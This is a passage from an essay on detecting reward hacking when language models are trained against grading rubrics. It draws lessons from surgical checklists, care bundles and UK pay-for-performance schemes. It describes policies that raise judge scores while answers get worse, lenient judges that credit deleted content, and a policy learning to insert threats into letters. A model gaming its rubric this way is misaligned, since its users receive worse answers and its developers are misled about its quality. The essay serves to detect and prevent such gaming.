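1. Before training, ask someone who has not seen the training rubric to write separate criteria for a few hundred new prompts. Include errors, irrelevant material and anything the answer should leave out. Save the starting model's answers to these prompts.
2. Check early and often. In one set of runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. A check every 20 steps would have caught this.
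3. At each check, have the training judge and a stronger judge from another company grade the same answers with the training rubric. Look at whether their scores move together.
4. Have judges compare whole answers with the starting model's, without the rubric and in both orders. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 points, enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. Ask a person who knows the subject to compare at least 50 pairs.
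5. Record the average length. If it grows, repeat the comparison with both models under the same limit, to see whether the preference depends on length.
6. Report presence-based and absence-based criteria separately. A rising total with flat or falling absence-based scores is a warning.
7. Delete the required content from some credited answers and grade them again. When Fan and Yoon did this, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%.
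8. Stop if judges without the rubric clearly prefer the starting model, or if held-out quality has not improved for three checks. Go back to the best checkpoint. Choose it on half of the prompts and measure its quality on the other half, because the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is.

The pattern of results then suggests what to revise.

| Finding | Likely fault | Change to try |
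|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises and the stronger judge's doesn't | Wrong credit | Split or reword the affected items, or replace the judge |
| Both scores rise, but judges without the rubric prefer the old answers for a reason that no item covers | An omission | Add a criterion for that fault |
| An item covers the fault, but bad answers still score well | Compensation | Group the items or add a gate |
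| Held-out quality rises and then falls | Too much training | Return to the best checkpoint, and try dropout in longer runs |

Suppose the trained policy's letters to the landlord now threaten legal action in every paragraph. If the rubric has no item about threats, the developer can add one that forbids them, confirm that the judge fails the threatening letters and passes firm but polite ones, and resume training from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared. If the rubric already has such an item, a duplicate would only add weight, and a gate would be clearer.

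Once a developer has added a criterion in response to a failure on the held-out prompts, those prompts no longer give independent evidence about that fault. The developer needs new prompts for the next check.

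## Finding which items do the work: safety checklists, care bundles and payment by indicator

A developer who adds a criterion after each failure can end up with a long list and have little idea which criteria still help. Hospitals have the same problem with safety checklists. They use these checklists to change what staff do, whereas examination checklists measure skill. Researchers can therefore compare the items staff complete with patient outcomes.

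### The surgical safety checklist

In 2008, the World Health Organization published a 19-item checklist for surgery. Staff go through it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. For example, they confirm the site of the operation and check that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) explain in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* that individual items could prompt specific steps, or the shared routine could improve communication and so prevent errors that no item mentions.

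The first study covered 7,688 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. A later study covered 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, and compared 215,741 operations in the three months before they adopted surgical checklists and the three months after. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in the first study, Ontario's rate would have been about 0.38%.

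Results also varied between hospitals. Three of the eight hospitals in the original study improved significantly. In Ontario, six improved significantly, three got worse and 92 showed no significant change. With 101 hospitals and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results. Many hospitals were probably too small for a real effect to reach significance, but the results show little sign of a large benefit everywhere.

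De Jager and colleagues reviewed 25 studies, including these two. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell in four of 18 and rose in one. Three of the four studies in developing countries found fewer deaths, but none of the 13 in developed countries did, although one Dutch study found a significant fall after adjusting for differences between patients. Hospitals in richer countries may already have been doing much of what the checklist requires, which would leave less room for improvement.

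Study design explains part of the disagreement. Only four of the 25 studies had a control group from the same period. Most of the others compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so the effects of other improvements made at the time could be mistaken for effects of the checklist.

Mejia, Mendonça and colleagues (2022), in *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, report that the death rate after heart surgery at a Brazilian hospital fell from 8.22% to 3.13% between 2013 and 2019, while use of a checklist rose from zero to 100%. But the largest one-year falls in the death rate came in 2014, before the hospital introduced the checklist, and in 2019, when checklist use rose only from 94% to 100%. The hospital had also begun presenting its results publicly every month and investigating the causes of deaths.

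Partial completion could hide a real benefit. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Khorshidifar, Kadkhodaee and Zamen, 2012) cites the same Dutch study, in which staff completed a median of 16 of the 22 items and finished the whole list in only 39% of operations. But comparing complete and incomplete checklists can exaggerate the benefit. In a British study, complications followed 11.2% of operations with a completed checklist and 16.9% of those without one. Emergencies leave less time for paperwork and lead to more complications, so the checklist may not have caused the difference.

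A randomized trial in two Norwegian hospitals has a similar weakness. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% with the checklist, but the researchers excluded the 25.6% of operations in the checklist group where staff had not followed the checklist. A developer would make the same mistake by evaluating a new criterion only on the prompts where the policy had learned to meet it.

Better teamwork could produce some of the gains without any particular checklist item. In an American study, complications fell from 23.9% to 15.9% after three sessions of team training, then to 8.2% after staff adopted the checklist. About half of the fall came before the checklist. Hospitals often introduce training and a checklist together, which makes their effects impossible to separate.

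A rough calculation shows how much a single item might contribute. Khorshidifar and colleagues cite evidence that the share of patients receiving antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83% after hospitals introduced the checklist, and that timely antibiotics cut infections of the surgical wound by 33% to 88%. If *c* is the share of patients who receive them on time and *e* is the proportional reduction in their risk, the infection rate changes by a factor of

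$$\frac{1-c_{\text{after}}\,e}{1-c_{\text{before}}\,e}$$

With the figures above, infections would fall by 11% to 47%. In the eight hospitals, they fell by 45%, from 6.2% to 3.4%. Timely antibiotics could explain anywhere from a quarter to nearly all of that fall, depending on how well they work.

### Completing more items without better outcomes

The BetterBirth trial, reported in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* (Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues, 2017), tested whether completing more items leads to better outcomes. Researchers divided 120 health facilities into matched pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching from nurses. Independent observers recorded 18 practices at some of the facilities, and the researchers followed about 157,000 mothers and babies for a week after birth.

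| Measure | Checklist and coaching | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Practices performed after 2 months | 73% | 42% |
| Practices performed after 12 months | 62% | 44% |
| Births followed by death or serious maternal illness | 15.1% | 15.3% |

Staff performed many more of the practices, but mothers and babies did no better. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction in bad outcomes to an 18% increase, so there could have been a moderate benefit, but not one as large as the completion rates might suggest.

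A later analysis, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, covered 3,274 of the observed births and found that each additional practice was associated with 18% lower odds that the baby would be stillborn or die within a week. At two months, staff with the checklist were performing about 5.6 more of the 18 practices than staff without it. If each extra practice had reduced the odds by 18%, the odds of death would have been about two thirds lower with the checklist (0.82^5.6 = 0.33). The trial found no reduction in these deaths. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that births differ in ways that affect both care and survival. For instance, staff may skip routine steps when a baby is already in danger, and some steps are impossible after a stillbirth.

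Semrau and colleagues maintain that the practices are useful, since each has separate evidence behind it. They suggest that staff may not have improved enough on the ones that mattered. Even with coaching, staff followed proper hand hygiene in only 35% of births. They measured blood pressure more often but did not give more magnesium sulfate, which prevents seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. The completion score counted each practice equally, even though measuring blood pressure helps only if someone acts on the result. Problems outside the checklist, such as poor nutrition or poor care after referral, may also have limited the benefit.

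Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020) found in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* that staff performed more of the practices when coaches visited more often, but health outcomes were no better.

*A Cluster Randomised Trial of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention* describes CHECKLIST-ICU, a trial in which 118 Brazilian intensive care units either continued their usual care or used a daily checklist, set daily goals and had someone remind the doctors of them. The checklist covered many areas of care, including infections, nutrition, sedation and antibiotics. The 2022 guideline *Strategies to prevent ventilator-associated pneumonia, ventilator-associated events, and nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia* reports that the trial found no significant difference in deaths or in pneumonia among patients on ventilators. The guideline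 also notes that staff were already following some of the practices, such as raising the head of the bed, and that the trial may have been too short.

### Separating the parts of a care bundle

A care bundle is a small set of practices that staff are supposed to perform together for the same patient. Because bundles are short and hospitals often record each practice, researchers can try to work out which ones matter.

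In *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, Furuya, Dick and colleagues (2011) studied a bundle for preventing bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. They analysed four practices: using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, choosing a safer vein and checking daily whether the patient still needs the line. They surveyed 250 hospitals with 415 intensive care units, 312 of which reported infection rates.

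Having a written policy made no difference to infection rates, and neither did monitoring it if staff followed it less than 95% of the time. Units that followed at least one practice other than chlorhexidine at least 95% of the time had about one fewer infection per 1,000 days of central-line use. Furuya and colleagues estimated that, for an average unit that followed none of these practices that often, following at least one that often would cut the rate from 2.72 to 1.69, or 38%.

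The study is weak evidence that one practice is enough, even though it found no significant extra benefit from following the whole bundle. Only 35 units reported following the whole bundle reliably, and the estimate ranged from 2.2 fewer infections per 1,000 days to 1.5 more. The comparison group also included units that followed some of the practices well. If one practice provides most of the benefit, many of those units were already following it, which would make the full bundle look less useful. No single practice had a significant effect in the analysis that included all four.

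Hospitals in the study by Furuya and colleagues reported both their own practices and their own infections, so a hospital that wanted to look good could have misreported both. To check for this bias, the researchers looked at pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the central-line bundle should not affect. Units that followed the bundle did not report less pneumonia, so neither dishonest reporting nor generally better care is a likely explanation for the link between the bundle and fewer central-line infections. A developer can run a similar check with a quality that a new criterion should not change. If a criterion about payment dates also seems to make letters more accurate about the law, the comparison may reflect some other difference between the training runs.

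Klompas and colleagues' *Associations Between Ventilator Bundle Components and Outcomes* (2016) examined another bundle, used for patients on ventilators at a Boston hospital. Several practices were associated with faster recovery, including regular tests of whether patients could breathe without the machine. But cleaning the mouth with chlorhexidine was associated with more deaths, and drugs to prevent stomach ulcers were associated with more pneumonia. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain some of these associations. Doctors try breathing tests on patients who are already recovering, and they give ulcer drugs to patients with a higher risk of bleeding.

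Later randomized trials tested both of the suspected items. In *Effect of oral chlorhexidine de-adoption and implementation of an oral care bundle* (Dale, Rose and colleagues, 2021), six intensive care units in Toronto stopped using chlorhexidine, in random order. Mortality was 21.2% before the change and 23.5% after it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of death could have been anywhere from 18% lower to 54% higher, so the trial can't show whether removing chlorhexidine helped, harmed or made no difference. It enrolled 3,260 patients instead of the planned 4,200. The units also introduced a new routine of tooth brushing and other mouth care when they stopped using chlorhexidine, so the trial can't isolate the effect of chlorhexidine.

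The evidence on ulcer drugs is clearer. The REVISE trial compared one of them, pantoprazole, with a placebo in 4,821 patients at 68 centres. The medical website Empendium reports that 23.2% of patients on the drug and 23.8% of those on the placebo developed pneumonia. *Cost-Effectiveness of Pantoprazole to Prevent Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Mechanically Ventilated Patients* reports serious bleeding in 1.0% and 3.5%, respectively. A hospital that had stopped giving the drug because of the 2016 association would have had one more serious bleed for every 40 patients and no less pneumonia. An unfavourable correlation alone is therefore a poor reason to delete an item, though it is a reason to test it.

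### Does a longer checklist tire people out?

Roybal, Tsao and colleagues surveyed 353 surgeons in North America for *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* (2018). Although 93.6% said their hospital followed surgical checklists, only 54.7% thought the lists made patients safer. Some wrote that the lists were too long, contained irrelevant items or had become a mindless routine. One surgeon, who was also a pilot, argued that checklists work only if they are short.

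Completion also fell towards the end of the procedure. In the survey, 83.8% of surgeons said they always did the checks before the incision, but only 29% always did the final ones. Fatigue is one possible reason, and Roybal and colleagues also suggest that the senior surgeon or anaesthetist may have left by then.

Timing seems to matter at least as much as length. *Surgical checklists* (O'Connor, Reddin and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 107 theatre staff at an Irish hospital. Staff tended to agree that colleagues sometimes left out sections and to disagree that everyone stopped to listen. Of 42 written comments about obstacles, six were about timing, all from anaesthetists, who were often busy with the patient's airway when the checks took place. Two comments complained of too much repetition, and three asked for more.

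These are opinions, and there is little direct evidence that extra items make people neglect the important ones, because none of the trials described here compared long and short versions of a checklist. A good test would give some operating theatres ten essential items and others the same ten plus ten less important ones. Observers would then record how carefully staff in each group carried out the essential items.

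Roybal and colleagues distinguish between going through a checklist, completing every part of it, and completing it with real attention. The same distinction applies to a language model judge, which can mark every criterion without reading the answer carefully. The experiments on judging showed that such a judge can become too lenient when it checks a whole list in one call.

### Paying doctors by indicator

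Paying staff to do what is on a checklist is closer to reinforcement learning than only reminding them to do it. Britain tried this on a large scale in 2004 with the Quality and Outcomes Framework. It initially had 146 indicators, and a general practice could earn up to about a quarter of its income from them. One type of indicator was the share of patients with a chronic disease whose blood pressure was below a target. Payment rose with that share up to a ceiling, and doctors could exclude patients for whom the target was unsuitable.

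*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) compared 23 paid activities with 19 unpaid ones at 148 English practices. Improvement sped up for 22 of the paid activities in the first year and then levelled off. The unpaid activities showed no overall effect at first, but by the third year they were significantly below the level that earlier trends had predicted. This shortfall does not mean that care got worse, and improvement might have slowed anyway. But it fits the concern that payment draws attention away from whatever the indicators leave out.

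In 2014, the scheme stopped paying for some indicators. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 of the removed indicators with six that remained. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year and hardly changed on the other six. The share of patients with high blood pressure who were recorded as receiving lifestyle advice fell by about 62 percentage points. Indicators based on laboratory results, which enter the record automatically, fell much less, by about 11 or 12 points in two examples.

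The difference suggests that doctors were still giving some of the advice they had stopped recording. Some of the earlier improvement may also have come from better recording. A language model's answer has no separate record, but a similar gap can appear when a criterion rewards statements that something was checked. If the developer removes that criterion, the statements may disappear without any change in the quality of the checking.

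### How payment shifts effort

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explain this kind of shift in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and an employer can pay only for what it can measure. When more effort on one task makes effort on another harder for the worker, a larger bonus for the measured task reduces work on the others. The employer may therefore do best to pay a small bonus or none, even for a task it can measure well.

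A simplified example has a doctor with ten hours to divide between measured work, *m*, and unmeasured work, *u*. Patients need both, so their benefit is *m* × *u*. The doctor receives a bonus *b* for each measured hour and also cares about patients to a degree θ, and so maximizes

$$bm+\theta m(10-m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of measured hours, which cannot exceed ten:

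$$m = 5+\frac{b}{2\theta}$$

| Concern for patients (θ) | Bonus (*b*) | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the table, a bonus that does little harm when the doctor cares a lot about patients ruins care when the doctor cares only about money. Halving the bonus for a doctor with little concern for patients raises the benefit from 9 to 21. Paying equally for the unmeasured work would restore the even split, but someone would first have to find a way to measure it.

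Real payment schemes can also increase the total hours worked, which this example keeps fixed. If measured and unmeasured work support each other, rewarding one can improve both. A doctor who sees a patient more often to check their blood pressure may also notice other problems.

### What carries over to training a model

Doctors' own professional standards and aims limit how far they will neglect unpaid work. A policy's good habits from earlier training act much like a small θ, but if a habit lowers reward, further training will tend to gradually remove it. So medical evidence that an incomplete list did little harm is only weak reassurance for someone training a model, particularly in a long training run.

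The benefits of checklists may not carry over to rubrics either. A surgical team reads the list while working and can use it to start a conversation, whereas a policy usually doesn't see its rubric. Putting a criterion in the policy's instructions is closer to giving surgeons a checklist. A developer can try this first, and may not need to train on the criterion if the instruction is enough.

Removing a criterion also differs from stopping a payment. British doctors knew that payment had stopped and could change what they did at once, but a policy keeps what it has learned until further training changes it. A test immediately after the removal would therefore show no effect, so the developer needs to continue training without the criterion while still measuring how often answers meet it. If that rate stays high and held-out quality doesn't fall, the criterion is probably no longer necessary.

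Developers have a large advantage over hospitals because they can assign criteria to training runs at random or by design and start each run from the same model. They can also test several criteria together. Suppose a developer has a fixed core list and three doubtful criteria, A, B and C. The table shows invented held-out scores from four runs.

| Run | A | B | C | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
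| 1 | yes | no | no | 62 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 60 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 57 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 65 |

The runs with A average 63.5 and those without it average 58.5, so A adds 5 points. By the same method, B adds 3 and C adds nothing. Each estimate uses all four runs. Training one policy on the core list and three others with one extra criterion each would also take four runs, but each estimate would use only two of them and have twice the variance. With seven criteria and eight runs, testing the criteria in combination gives each estimate a quarter of the variance it would have if they were tested one at a time.

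The combined design assumes that the criteria's effects add up, and this assumption fails when criteria overlap. Suppose A and B fix the same problem, so using both adds 5 points instead of 8. The fourth run then scores 62, and C appears to lower quality by 1.5 points although it has no effect. Before deleting C, the developer should run the other four combinations, which would reveal the overlap.
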